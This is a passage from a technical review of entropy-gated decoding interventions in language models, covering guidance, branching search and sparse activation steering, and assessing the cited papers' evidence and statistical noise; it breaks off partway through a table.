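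Those gains come from a test with only 30 problems. *Stepwise Think-Critique* (2025) repeated an eight-run evaluation of another model on the same test 16 times, and the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points. That implies a standard deviation of about 2.8 points for the difference between two such scores. *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026) found consistent results, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.2 points when each score used 32 runs. The best gains for DeepSeek-R1-7B and Ling-mini-2.0 are much larger than this variation, but the Qwen3 models' gains of 3.3 to 5.0 points are less than two standard deviations.

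Choosing the threshold that scored best on the test itself also inflates the gains. If all five thresholds had the same true accuracy, the highest of the five scores would exceed it by about 2.3 points on average. The results for Ling-mini-2.0 look especially doubtful. With a threshold of 2.0, guidance acted on only one token in 10,000, yet the score was 5 points higher than without guidance. The unguided score was probably low by chance, so the model's 11.3-point gain, the largest in the table, is probably too high.

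Yang and colleagues suggest choosing the threshold on separate data. Their other benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, science, mathematics and programming, can roughly serve as that data. On these, a threshold of 0.5 gave the best or nearly the best average for all five models. On AIME, the same threshold raised scores by an average of 3.3 points over no guidance and 5.5 over dense guidance, although DeepSeek-R1-7B scored 2.5 points lower than with no guidance. The gain over dense guidance is the more reliable of the two.

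In a test on Qwen3-8B, guidance only at tokens with an entropy above 1.5 raised accuracy from 73.8% to 78.3%, while guidance only at the other 98% of tokens lowered it to 71.7%. Neither change is far outside the noise, but the 6.7-point gap between the two results is more convincing. Yang and colleagues also describe a case in which dense guidance made the model alternate between making a claim and retracting it. They think that guidance at low-entropy tokens disrupts reasoning that was already stable.

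The other benchmarks used greedy decoding. The best threshold raised the average score by 1.0 to 3.4 points for four of the models and by 9.3 points for DeepSeek-R1-7B. Part of that larger gain came from GPQA, where the unguided model kept repeating itself and scored 29.3%. With guidance it scored 51.5%, so the method was partly correcting a known fault of greedy decoding.

It isn't clear that the words "OUTPUT ERROR" work by identifying errors. Yang and colleagues also tried "OUTPUT CORRECT" and "apple" as contrast prompts, and both improved accuracy over no guidance, though less than "OUTPUT ERROR" did. Some of the benefit may therefore come from disturbing the model's prediction at uncertain tokens in almost any way.

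But a bad intervention can still greatly reduce accuracy when applied to a small share of tokens. In another experiment on Ling-mini-2.0, Yang and colleagues replaced the guidance formula with a contrastive one that subtracts $\alpha$ times the contrasting log-probability. With $\alpha = 0.5$, selective intervention reached 70.0% accuracy. With $\alpha = 1.5$, accuracy fell to 10.0%, even though the method intervened at only 11.3% of tokens. When the two distributions agree, subtracting 1.5 times the log-probability reverses the ranking, so the least likely tokens are favoured.

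### Branching at uncertain steps

Search methods explore several continuations and keep the most promising. *Entropy-Gated Branching for Efficient Test-Time Reasoning* (Li, Callanan and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of beam search as its main baseline. This version keeps four partial solutions and extends each by one reasoning step in four different ways. It then scores the 16 candidates with a process reward model, which rates individual steps, and keeps the best four.

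Entropy-Gated Branching produces four continuations only where the model is uncertain:

1. The model writes the next step of each partial solution and the software monitors the entropy.
2. If the entropy never exceeds the threshold, that solution gets only one continuation.
3. If it does, the software goes back to the first uncertain token and generates four continuations from there.
4. The process reward model scores all the candidates and keeps the best four.

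If only one of the four partial solutions is uncertain, there are seven candidates to score instead of 16. Li and colleagues give limited evidence for branching at uncertain points. Of the 50 entropy spikes they examined, 39 coincided with a flawed reasoning step, but they give no comparable figure for confident tokens.

The experiments covered six models, tested on mathematics and on practice questions for the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams. The table gives accuracy in percent on MATH-500. "Majority vote" takes the most common answer from 16 independent attempts.

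| Model | Ordinary decoding | Majority vote | Beam search | Entropy-Gated Branching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 70.4 | 74.2 | 73.8 | 77.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | 82.8 | 78.6 | 81.2 | 83.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.4 | 78.4 | 82.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.8 | 42.8 | 45.8 | 44.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.0 | 56.4 | 55.8 | 56.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.8 | 57.8 | 60.2 | 62.2 |

Across all five benchmarks, selective branching beat beam search in 20 of 30 comparisons, tied in two and lost in eight. Its average lead was 1.3 points, most of which came from the Level II CFA questions. Its speed advantage was clearer, as it ran 31% to 75% faster.

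Much of the improvement over ordinary decoding comes from using a process reward model. This model has 7 billion parameters, more than four of the six models it was used with. Replacing it with a different reward model lowered the smallest Llama model's MATH-500 score from 45.8% to 39.6% with beam search, and from 44.2% to 39.4% with selective branching. For that Llama model, the choice of reward model mattered more than whether to branch everywhere or selectively.

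The method also adds less when the model already writes a long chain of reasoning before answering. On the Level II CFA questions, it raised Qwen3-8B's score by 9.7 points in normal mode but by 4.2 in thinking mode. For Qwen3-1.7B, the gain shrank from 11.9 points in normal mode to almost nothing in thinking mode.

Li and colleagues tuned the threshold by sweeping over values on what they describe as validation sets. The best values for Qwen3 models on MATH-500 were 2.5 to 3 bits (about 1.7 to 2.1 nats), well above the thresholds that worked best for guidance. But the sweep's scores for beam search and majority voting match the final test results in 23 of 24 cases. Either the tuning used the test problems, or those scores were copied from the test results and aren't comparable with the rest of the sweep. Copying could explain the odd drop in Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 82.4% with branching at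 every step to 69.0% with a threshold of 0.5 bits.

### Branching without a judge

Evans, Ganesh and Ardon (2026), in *Entropy-informed Decoding*, adjust the number of branches gradually and need no reward model. Their method, EDEN, looks for the answer to which the model gives the highest overall probability, after adjusting for length. At each token, the number of candidates it tries is

$$B_t = \max\left(1, \left\lfloor B_{\max}\,\frac{H_t}{\ln |V|} \right\rfloor\right)$$

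where $|V|$ is the vocabulary size and $B_{\max}$ is 5 in the main experiments. Since $\ln |V|$ is the largest possible entropy, a second branch requires 40% of the maximum. For Llama 3.2, with its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, that is 4.7 nats, as much uncertainty as an even choice among 110 tokens. If the software computes entropy over a shortlist of ten tokens, which the method allows, 0.92 nats is enough.

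Evans and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-3B with a limit of 400 tokens per answer. Beam search kept three partial answers. The figures in brackets in the table are the average number of expansions, each of which extends a partial answer by one token.

| Benchmark | Greedy (%) | Majority of five (%) | Beam search (%) | EDEN (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 73.5 | 78.7 | 81.5 (1,200) | 80.5 (598) |
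| MATH500 | 27.4 | 30.8 | 29.2 (1,200) | 32.8 (840) |
| HumanEval (programming) | 27.0 | 19.6 | 28.8 (1,200) | 31.3 (965) |
| SciBench (science) | 4.9 | 4.1 | 6.9 (1,200) | 7.4 (1,018) |

EDEN did about as well as beam search. Its leads on three benchmarks are all within the margins of error, and the probability that it is better overall is only about 78% under the paper's statistical model.

EDEN may save less computation than it appears to. The count for beam search is 1,200 expansions on every benchmark, exactly three times the 400-token limit, so it seems to have been calculated as if no answer finished early. School mathematics answers are often short, which could account for part of EDEN's lower count. Uneven branching is also harder to run in parallel, so fewer expansions don't necessarily mean a faster answer. The 400-token limit probably lowered accuracy too, since Li and colleagues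 measured 39.0% on MATH-500 with the same model and ordinary decoding.

Evans and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, branching more where entropy is higher finds more probable text than using a fixed number of branches with the same total computation. More probable text isn't always more accurate, so the proof doesn't guarantee better reasoning.

### More randomness or less?

These results seem to conflict. Wang and colleagues improved accuracy by making uncertain tokens more random, while Yang and colleagues present guidance as a way to reduce uncertainty at the same kind of token. A difference in models can't fully explain the conflict, because both groups tested Qwen3-8B on AIME 2024.

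A better explanation is that guidance can reorder the candidate tokens. If the error prompt produced a flat distribution, guidance with $\omega = 1.5$ would be the same as lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.67. That would favour the tokens the model already ranked highest, and Wang and colleagues found that lowering the temperature at uncertain tokens did harm. A useful error prompt can instead let guidance move a better token from second place to first. Both findings make sense if the model often ranks the candidates wrongly at uncertain tokens. Raising the temperature makes lower-ranked candidates more likely to be chosen, while guidance is meant to pick out the good ones.

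The words that changed under guidance fit this explanation. Yang and colleagues examined science questions that Qwen3-8B got right only with guidance. At uncertain positions, the guided model used words such as "however", "perhaps" and "wait" more often, and generic words such as "the" less often. Guidance seems to have led the model to reconsider its reasoning, although it was meant to make the model more certain.

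Entropy-Gated Branching generates more varied continuations and then selects among them. In an example from Li and colleagues, choosing a different token at an uncertain point lowered the entropy of the text that followed, so more variety at one token can lead to more confidence later. EDEN also differs from lowering the sampling temperature, because the most probable complete answer may begin with a token that wasn't the model's first choice.

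Different starting temperatures could also explain some of the conflict. Wang and colleagues started at 1, and Yang and colleagues at 0.6 on AIME. *EAGer* (2025), which describes another method that branches at uncertain tokens, reports that SmolLM 3B generally did better at a higher temperature and DeepSeek 8B at a lower one. Each model did better at the temperature where it generated more tokens, so part of the effect may come from longer reasoning. *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) found that models solve different hard problems at different temperatures, in which case no single temperature would be best for a whole benchmark.

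The data don't distinguish between these explanations, because none of the four main studies compares its method with any of the others. A direct test would apply split temperatures, guidance and branching to the same model, with the same starting temperature and the same amount of computation. It would also need a version of guidance that only lowers the temperature at uncertain tokens, to show whether the error prompt does anything beyond making the model's token choices less random.

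## Does activation steering need to act at every token?

Activation steering can keep much of its effect when it acts at only some tokens, even randomly chosen ones. How many tokens it needs depends on the behaviour; reducing toxicity takes far fewer than making text sound fearful. In the one direct comparison, steering at uncertain tokens had no clear advantage over steering at random ones, though the entropy gate, which selects the uncertain tokens, acted one token late. In mathematics, steering only uncertain tokens has raised accuracy slightly, while steering every token has lowered it. Unlike a change to the logits, a steered activation stays in the model's cache of earlier tokens and can influence every later token.

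### How an edit outlasts its token

At every layer, a language model computes two lists of numbers from each token's hidden state, a key and a value, and saves them in the key–value cache. When it processes a later token, an operation called attention uses the keys to calculate a weight for each earlier position, then takes a weighted average of the values.

Adding a vector at a middle layer changes the keys and values that the layers above store for that position, so it can influence later tokens even if the next token stays the same. Changing the logits can affect later text only by changing which token is chosen, because the logits are computed after the last layer and changing them doesn't alter the key-value cache.

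Suppose the software adds $\alpha v$ at a set $S$ of earlier positions. In the next layer, the output of attention at a later position $t$ changes by roughly

$$\alpha\Big(\sum_{j\in S} a_{tj}\Big) W_V v$$

where $a_{tj}$ is the weight of position $j$ in the average and $W_V$ is the matrix that turns hidden states into values. (This ignores normalisation and any change in the weights themselves.) If a random gate opens at half of the generated tokens, those tokens get about half of the weight that falls on generated text. A token that the gate skips therefore still receives about half the indirect push that it would get from dense steering.

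Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025) give an example of this indirect influence in *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation*. They asked Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to repeat the sentence "It is snowing." and added a past-tense direction only at the verb tokens in the prompt. The model wrote "It was snowing." The prompt's text was unchanged, so the edit must have acted through the cache. Steering only the last verb token in the prompt had no effect.

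*KV Cache Steering for Controlling Frozen LLMs* (2025) uses the same route. It edits the cache once instead of steering at each step, and describes this as more efficient and more stable than ordinary activation steering.

A persistent steering effect can also do harm. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) steered Qwen3-8B towards five concepts in 20-turn conversations, keeping the cache from turn to turn. It tested contrastive activation addition (CAA), a common method that adds the average difference between two sets of activations. With CAA, the share of replies that were both fluent and on the concept fell from 36% to 10%, because the model got stuck in repetition loops. With the paper's own method, the share fell only from 93% to 80%.

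The cache may not fully explain that decline. Repetitive text from earlier turns also stays in the conversation, where it encourages more repetition. Results with a system prompt, which involves no steering, also fell from 91% to 71%.

### Steering at random tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *A Coin Flip Per Token*, tested whether steering needs to act at every token. They derived their steering direction from a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a hidden state as a combination of many features, only a few of which are active at once. They ran it on texts that showed the target behaviour and on neutral texts, and picked the ten features whose average activity differed most between the two sets. They then added up those features' directions and scaled the result to length 1 to get the steering vector $v$.

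The software adds $\alpha v$ to the hidden state at one middle layer with probability $p$, independently at each token. The researchers chose the strength $\alpha$ using dense steering and kept it fixed as they lowered $p$, so they did not tune the sparse versions separately.

The experiments tested Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2 2B on two tasks. In the first, the models continued toxic text, and steering was meant to make the continuations less toxic. In the second, the models continued neutral text, and steering was meant to make the continuations express fear or sadness. Separate classifiers scored up to 128 tokens of each continuation, excluding the prompt.

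With Llama, steering half of the tokens achieved over 95% of the toxicity reduction from steering every token. Steering emotions required more tokens, and steering 70% of them gave over 75% of the full effect. In five of the six combinations of model and target, steering randomly chosen tokens also beat a carefully written prompt at one or more steering rates.

The study also tested steering only the first 32 or 64 tokens, with one coin toss per response to decide whether to steer that window. At the same nominal probability, this did worse than tossing a coin at every token, which had about twice the effect of the 32-token window for fear in Llama. But the window method also steers far fewer tokens. The results for Gemma include the share of tokens that each method actually steered.

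| Positions steered | Share of tokens (%) | Reduction in toxicity | Gain in fear probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.8 | 0.122 | 0.012 |
| Random | 28.7 | 0.193 | 0.055 |
| Random | 49.2 | 0.237 | 0.108 |
| Random | 70.6 | 0.252 | 0.165 |
| Random | 86.9 | 0.263 | 0.251 |
| First 32 tokens, in 90% of responses | 27.4 | 0.230 | 0.070 |
| First 64 tokens, in 90% of responses | 53.1 | 0.232 | 0.135 |

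In Gemma, steering 11% of tokens gave nearly half of the toxicity reduction that steering 87% did, but only 5% of the gain in fear. Steering 87% of tokens instead of 49% more than doubled the gain in fear. These results therefore offer little support for the idea that most steering towards an emotion is redundant.

In these rows, steering the opening window works about as well as random steering at similar shares of tokens, or slightly better. When the window is steered with a smaller probability, random steering usually does better on toxicity. Extending the window from 32 to 64 tokens hardly changed toxicity but nearly doubled the gain in fear. A continuation that starts politely seems to stay polite, whereas increasing fear takes repeated steering.

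These results weaken the version of the entropy claim in which sparse steering must select uncertain tokens to be effective. If a fifth of the tokens are uncertain, about four fifths of a random gate's interventions fall on confident ones, yet the gate can still keep most of the effect.

These results don't show that uncertain tokens are unimportant. A gate that opens half the time still steers at about half of the uncertain tokens. If a response has 20 of them, the chance of missing them all is less than one in a million. The study couldn't test whether the same number of interventions would do more at uncertain tokens because it had no entropy gate.

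### Entropy against chance

A later paper by the same group, Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), *Right Token, Right Time*, makes that comparison. It uses the same two models and the same three targets, with a steering direction built in the same way. Within each combination of model and target, only the gate changes. The researchers adjusted every gate to steer the same share of tokens and then checked the actual rates on the test prompts. The main gates were:

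- a random gate
- two entropy gates, one that opens when entropy is high and one that opens when it has risen since the previous token
- a projection gate, which opens when the hidden state points least towards the target behaviour
- a feedback gate, which also takes into account how far recent tokens have fallen short of the target

The feedback gate steers token $t$ with probability

$$p_t = p_0 + e_t + 0.2\,\bar e_t$$

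limited to between 0 and 1. Here $e_t$ is the shortfall from the target in standard deviations, $\bar e_t$ is a running average over roughly the last five tokens, and $p_0$ sets the overall rate. A shortfall of 0.3 raises the probability by 0.3 at once and by up to another 0.06 if it persists.

The projection and feedback gates had the largest effects in all six combinations of model and target. At the smallest intervention rates, their effects were two to three times those of the entropy and random gates. The entropy gates fell furthest behind at these rates, so selecting uncertain tokens had no clear advantage over selecting tokens at random. At higher rates, the gates' results converged, as they must when nearly every token is steered.

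The feedback gate achieved 89% to 92% of the full effect on emotions while steering about half of the tokens. This suggests that the random gate requires higher rates partly because it steers tokens that are already close to the target.

The entropy gate in this study was at a disadvantage, however, because it used the entropy from the previous step. Entropy is available only after the last layer, so a gate can't use it to steer the same prediction without repeating the computation.

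Suppose the model has written "The reason is" and the entropy of the next token is high. The model chooses "that" without steering, and the gate opens only afterwards, so the steering affects the word after "that". The test therefore shows that a delayed entropy gate does poorly at changing toxicity and emotion, but not how a correctly timed one would do.

The study used the entropy criterion from Hu and colleagues' method but not the value model. It added the same vector at every high-entropy position, whereas a value model can favour different words at different positions.

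### Repeating the uncertain step

Hyperbolic Entropy Steering (HEST), from *Hesitation Has a Geometry* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026), avoids the delay. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, HEST deletes that position's keys and values from the cache, runs the model again on the same token with an edited hidden state, and chooses the next token from the new distribution. The keys and values from this second run stay in the cache. Each steered token requires one extra single-token pass through the model.

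Zhang, Ma and colleagues report that the model's predictions are usually confident again one position after a high-entropy token, so a gate with a one-token delay would apply many of its interventions to confident predictions.

HEST chooses the direction of each edit with a small probe network trained to rank hidden states by the entropy of the prediction that follows. The probe represents these states in hyperbolic space, a curved geometry that suits branching structures. Each edit moves the hidden state towards the region where predictions tend to have low entropy. Neither the probe nor the gate uses information about which answers are correct.

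The main experiments tested three models on two sets of mathematics problems, with greedy decoding. HEST raised average accuracy in all six combinations, by 0.08 to 1.07 points. It steered only 0.8% to 3.0% of the tokens in the median solution, depending on the combination. The strongest evidence came from a larger test on 5,000 MATH problems, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct improved from 75.8% to 76.8%, with 134 problems newly solved and 86 newly failed. If HEST had no effect, a difference that large would occur about once in 670 tests.

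Zhang, Ma and colleagues tested whether the choice of position matters by applying steps of the same length at different positions, using that model on 500 problems.

| Positions steered | Share of tokens (%) | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 74.2 |
| Uncertain tokens | 1.1 | 76.0 |
| Start of each reasoning step | 1.4 | 73.8 |
| Every token | 100 | 74.0 |

Steering uncertain tokens did better than steering a similar number of tokens at the start of reasoning steps. It also beat steering every token by ten problems, but this result comes from a single trained probe, and the gain of 1.8 points over no steering is larger than the method's usual gain. The table also has no control that steers at random positions. Such a control would probably leave accuracy about the same, because the model would be confident at most of those positions, and an edit this small would seldom change the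 next token there.

Choosing uncertain positions wasn't enough by itself to improve accuracy. With HEST's gate and edit size but random directions, average accuracy over the six combinations fell by 0.07 points. It fell by 0.22 points with a fixed direction and by 0.53 with HEST's direction reversed. HEST itself, using the same trained probes, gained 0.64 points.

Neither paper settles whether entropy is a better way than chance to choose which tokens to steer. One compares the two but steers too late, while the other gets the timing right but has no random control. A correctly timed entropy gate still needs testing against a random gate that steers at the same rate, with both behaviour and reasoning measured.

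### Why random gates can work here

In Hu and colleagues' value-guided decoding, random gates did much worse than entropy gates at the same intervention rate. This conflicts less with the coin-toss result than it seems to, because Hu and colleagues compared random gates with entropy gates, while *A Coin Flip Per Token* compared them with dense steering. A random gate can keep most of the effect of dense intervention and still be a poor way to use a limited number of interventions. In *Right Token, Right Time*, for example, the random gate did far worse than the projection and feedback gates at low intervention rates.

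But the two kinds of intervention do differ in how well entropy works as a gate, and one likely reason is that the effects of steering persist. Reweighting a confident prediction usually leaves the same token in place, so it has no further effect. Steering at the same position changes the cache even if the next token stays the same, so it is less likely to be wasted.

The size of this effect is unknown. In the coin-toss experiments, steering also changed the words, and the model would have continued from those words even with a cache computed without steering. To separate the two influences, researchers could recompute the cache from the same text, without steering, before each token that the gate skips. If the steered behaviour then weakened sharply, much of it must have depended on the steered cache.

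Whether steering needs to act at every token probably also depends on the task. Almost any sentence can be made more fearful or less toxic, and one vector can push in that direction at many positions. A mathematical solution may depend on a particular choice, such as which angle in a triangle is the right angle. In one of HEST's examples, the model was uncertain at that choice, and steering there led to the correct answer. But in most of the other problems that HEST newly solved, the first word to change was only a matter of phrasing.

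Reducing toxicity may also take fewer interventions than adding fear because the software keeps the hidden state's component along the steering direction between 0 and 40 after each edit. Suppression can therefore remove the toxic component but can't push it below zero. Steering has little effect on a token whose state has no such component, so skipping that token makes little difference.

The classifiers may exaggerate how much of dense steering's effect sparse steering preserves, because their scores have a floor and a ceiling. In one toxicity example, both dense steering and steering half of the tokens reduced the probability of toxicity from 0.17 to about 0.0001. In one fear example, both reached 0.98. If most responses were like these, dense steering could have a much stronger effect without the scores showing it. Hu and colleagues' reward scores cover a wider range and respond to more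 than one quality of the text, so they leave more room for differences between gates to show.

Persistence and the choice of task both explain why steering at confident tokens can work. The limits of the classifiers explain why making half of the interventions might look as good as making all of them, but not why the projection gate beat the entropy gate, since the same classifiers scored both gates.

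### Other ways to choose the tokens

Several methods adjust steering strength at each token, mostly based on signs of the behaviour they want to change. In *Steer Where It Matters*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) try to stop vision-language models from describing objects that aren't in an image. At each token, their method computes the next-token distribution with and without the image and steers more strongly when the KL divergence between the two is large. With the default settings, the strength is about 0.14 at a token of average sensitivity and reaches half its maximum of 1.5 only when the divergence is about 0.75 nats.

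The method can also use entropy to cap the strength:

$$\lambda_t = \min\!\left(\lambda_t^{\text{image}},\; \lambda_{\max}\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{\bar H_t - b}{s}\right)\right)$$

Here $\lambda_t^{\text{image}}$ is the strength computed from the image comparison, $\bar H_t$ is the standardised entropy, $\sigma$ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and $b$ and $s$ set where and how steeply it rises. Strong steering requires high entropy, but high entropy alone isn't enough. If the model is uncertain between two phrasings and the image makes no difference, the strength stays low.

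Varying the steering strength worked better than fixing it when LLaVA-1.5-7B was tested on the AMBER benchmark. The model's hallucination rate fell from 36.4% without steering to 28.1% with fixed strength and 19.7% with varying strength. The share of objects in the image that the model mentioned fell from 50.3% to 44.5% with fixed strength, but rose to 51.8% with varying strength.

However, these results provide little evidence about entropy, because the cap is optional, the default version uses a different measure of confidence, and no experiment tests the cap separately. The method also doesn't save computation, since running the model both with and without the image doubles the time per token.

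Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Token-Aware Editing of Internal Activations for Large Language Model Alignment*, use each token's hidden state and the model's prediction to estimate how misaligned the token is, then set the steering strength accordingly. They report a 25.8% improvement over a baseline on their main measure of truthfulness. The method also combines information from different tokens to find a better steering direction, so varying the strength may account for only part of the gain.

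*GAPS* (2026) treats each number in the hidden state separately, changing it only when its current value is more typical of the unwanted behaviour than of the wanted one. Like the projection gate, it depends on what the model is currently expressing, not on how uncertain the next token is.

*Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) describes a method that steers when the model is uncertain at the start of a reasoning step. It then steers every token until the step ends, including tokens the model is confident about. The strength depends on how the starting entropy ranks against a set of earlier examples, so a step that starts at the 80th percentile gets a strength of 0.8.

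Experiments on verb tense show that where steering is applied can matter a lot, even when the model is probably confident. Klerings and colleagues found that steering during generation worked best just before the verb. In one example, steering the token before the verb produced "It was snowing", but steering the verb itself was too late to change anything. Steering late in the sentence made the model drift into a different sentence that began "It was a day".

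The model was copying a sentence from its prompt, so it was probably almost certain that the next word was "is". An entropy gate would then have skipped the position where steering worked. Klerings and colleagues didn't measure entropy, and their study of positions used only three examples per task, so this is more a counterexample than a general rule. In larger tests that steered at every generated token, steering successfully changed the tense in 94% to 96% of freely written sentences but in at most 73% of cases where the prompt contained examples to follow. Confident predictions may therefore be harder, but not impossible, to steer.

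Choosing better positions also can't make steering fully predictable. *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied 100 concepts and found that the same kind of steering can succeed on one input and fail on another, even when its direction is well aligned with the target. The paper attributes this to overlap between the directions that represent different concepts. Its analysis implies that the usual steering vectors don't contain enough information to predict which inputs steering will work on.

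## How much quality does selective intervention preserve?

Intervening at fewer tokens usually gives more fluent and less repetitive text than intervening at every token, and it saves most of the guide's computation. But in most comparisons, intervening at fewer tokens also weakens the overall intervention, so they don't show how much quality selectivity preserves for the same change in behaviour. The closest thing to a fair test was steering only the first few tokens, which often kept most of the control and did less harm to general ability. Gates that select uncertain tokens have not yet been tested this way.

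### Five kinds of cost

An intervention can reduce or use up:

- closeness to the base model, measured by the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses
- fluency, usually measured by perplexity (how improbable a separate language model finds the text) and by how often phrases recur
- task ability, measured by accuracy on tests that have nothing to do with the target behaviour
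- diversity, either within one response or between responses to the same prompt
- computing time and memory

Drift from the base model and perplexity don't always reflect quality. A model that switches from complying with a harmful request to refusing it has to drift from the base model, and that drift is the purpose of the intervention. Repetitive text is easy to predict, so it can have low perplexity and still be bad. Fluency scores also don't measure side effects on other behaviours. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three models and found widespread, often asymmetric side effects. For example, steering behaviour A could strengthen B while steering B weakened A.

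### Drift adds up over a response

The probability of a response is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm of the ratio between two models' probabilities is a sum over tokens. Averaging over responses from the guided model $q$ gives

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p) = \mathbb{E}_{y\sim q}\Big[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\,\|\,p(\cdot\mid y_{<t})\big)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the base model and $y_{<t}$ is the text before position $t$. The expected drift of a response is therefore the sum of the drifts at its positions.

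In an example response of 1,000 tokens, two tokens are equally likely at 200 positions, and one token has a probability of 0.99 at the other 800. Guidance favours one of the two tokens by 1 at every position, and at the confident positions it favours the unlikely one. With $\beta = 1$, the divergences worked out earlier are 0.111 nats at each evenly split position and 0.0097 nats at each confident one.

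| Positions | Number | Drift (nats) | Gain in expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even choices | 200 | 22.2 | 46.2 |
| Confident | 800 | 7.7 | 13.4 |

A gate that skips the confident positions removes 80% of the guide's calls but only about a quarter of the drift. It also loses 22% of the reward gain, which, like drift, adds up across positions if the values are exact. With a perfect guide, the gate therefore mainly saves computation, as the earlier formulas implied. If the guide agreed with the model at the confident positions, the gate would remove only about 9% of the drift.

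Even the gated response drifts far from the base model by this measure. Choosing the best of eight complete responses can't make any response more than eight times as likely as before, so the drift is at most ln 8, or about 2.1 nats. Hu and colleagues found that guiding about 20% of tokens usually matched the reward of best-of-eight. If real guidance drifts roughly as much as the example, it reaches that reward with less computation but ends up further from the base model.

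### Why a noisy guide changes the sum

The calculation changes when the value model makes mistakes. Suppose that at one position in a hundred, it favours a bad token by 5 instead of 1. Where the base model is evenly split, the error raises that token's probability from 50% to 99% and causes a drift of 0.65 nats, though the base model would have written the token half the time anyway. Where the base model is confident, the error raises a token's probability from 1% to 60% and causes a drift of 2.1 nats.

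With eight such errors among the 800 confident positions, the guided model writes about five wrong tokens there, while the base model would almost never write any. The drift at confident positions rises from 7.7 to 24.4 nats, compared with a rise from 22.2 to 23.3 at the even choices, which have two errors. The gate now removes half of the total drift, and the drift due to errors adds no reward. Scoring more candidates also gives the guide more chances to overrate a bad one. Hu and colleagues' value model scores ten, and at confident positions most of them are very unlikely.

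### Stronger guidance at fewer tokens

Hu and colleagues varied the guidance strength $\beta$ and the intervention rate together, using Qwen3-1.7B, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B on 100 harmful prompts and 100 everyday requests. The strengths ranged up to infinity, where the value model alone chooses among the candidates. When they guided every token, increasing $\beta$ did not reliably raise the reward, and on everyday requests it lowered the reward of both Qwen models considerably. Guiding fewer tokens let them use a higher strength and get a better score.

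The judge comes from the same series as the reward model that trained the guide, so its scores should, if anything, favor the kind of text the guide was trained to produce. The fall in reward therefore suggests that the guide was making errors and not just trading one quality for another. That fits the calculation above, but the sweep doesn't record which positions the errors came from.

Hu and colleagues also tracked average entropy, a rough indicator of diversity. Moderate selective guidance made the model more certain, bringing it closer to the instruction-trained version. Too much guidance made entropy rise again, which they attribute to noise at positions where the model had been confident. Between strengths of 0.5 and 4, entropy kept falling while the reward often levelled off or dropped, so stronger guidance often reduced diversity without improving the answers.

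One of their examples illustrates how dense guidance might introduce factual errors. When asked who first refused to give up her bus seat during the civil rights movement, Qwen3-1.7B named "Mississippi Jim Hightower" under dense guidance and Rosa Parks with guidance at 30% of tokens. But the unguided model also got it wrong, and these are single sampled answers.

A much simpler guide also works best at an intermediate strength. In *Steering Language Models Before They Speak*, An, Park and colleagues (2026) count which words are typical of a style. At every token, they add a constant to the logits of the most typical half of the model's top 100 candidates. When Llama-3.1-8B rewrote news articles for a target reading level, accuracy rose from 64.7% with a constant of 1 to 84.5% with 1.5, then fell at 2 and 2.5. An and colleagues think the larger constants select words that don't fit the context.

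Low-entropy positions could be part of the reason. If a model gives 99% to a token that isn't typical of the style, a constant of 1.5 can raise the chance of a different token from 1% to 4.3%, and a constant of 2.5 can raise it to 11%. Over hundreds of tokens, this would disrupt many words. An entropy gate would prevent these disruptions, but the experiments didn't include one.

### Fluency under sparse steering

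The basic measurements for activation steering come from *A Coin Flip Per Token*, in which Eshraghi and colleagues steered randomly chosen tokens. When they reduced toxicity in Gemma-2 2B, perplexity and the share of repeated phrases rose steadily with the fraction of tokens steered and were near their highest when they steered every token. These results already include three safeguards: restoring the hidden state's original length after each edit, limiting its component along the steering direction, and penalising repetition. On a subset of the prompts, the safeguards cut perplexity from about 82 to 30 and repetition by about two thirds, so they matter a great deal for fluency however the tokens are chosen.

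The curves are hard to interpret because the steering strength was the same at every intervention rate. Steering fewer tokens at a fixed strength does less damage but also changes the behaviour less. A developer could get some of the same improvement by steering every token more gently.

In a second experiment, which is more useful here, Eshraghi and colleagues looked for the strength at each rate that made text most fearful while keeping it fluent. The best strength rose as the rate fell in both Gemma and Llama. Sparse steering therefore allows stronger steering at each token, much as Hu and colleagues found for guided decoding.

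A higher strength is also needed to make up for the skipped tokens. Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, consider replacing steering of strength $\lambda$ at a set of positions $S$ with steering at a single position $j$. The strength that comes closest to the same attention output is

$$\beta^* = \lambda\,\frac{\sum_{i\in S} a_i}{a_j}$$

where $a_i$ is the attention weight on position $i$. (This $\beta^*$ is a steering strength, not the guidance strength used above.) If ten positions receive equal attention, steering one of them takes ten times the strength. In OLMo 3 7B, the predicted strength gave the closest match of those tested. But as Zhu and Zhu point out, matching dense steering this closely may reproduce its costs too.

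### Different gates at the same rate

In *Right Token, Right Time*, Eshraghi and colleagues measured the quality of Gemma-2 2B's answers to 200 everyday requests while steering it away from toxicity. The gates are those described in the previous section, including the entropy gate that acts one token late. Diversity is the share of distinct pairs among all adjacent word pairs in an answer. The win rate is how often a judge preferred the steered answer to the unsteered one, with GPT-5 mini's rate first and Claude Sonnet 4.6's second.

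| Gate | Perplexity, 20% steered | Perplexity, 50% steered | Perplexity, 80% steered | Diversity, 50% steered | Win rates, 50% steered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 25.6 | 30.2 | 39.9 | 0.81 | 50.1, 52.3 |
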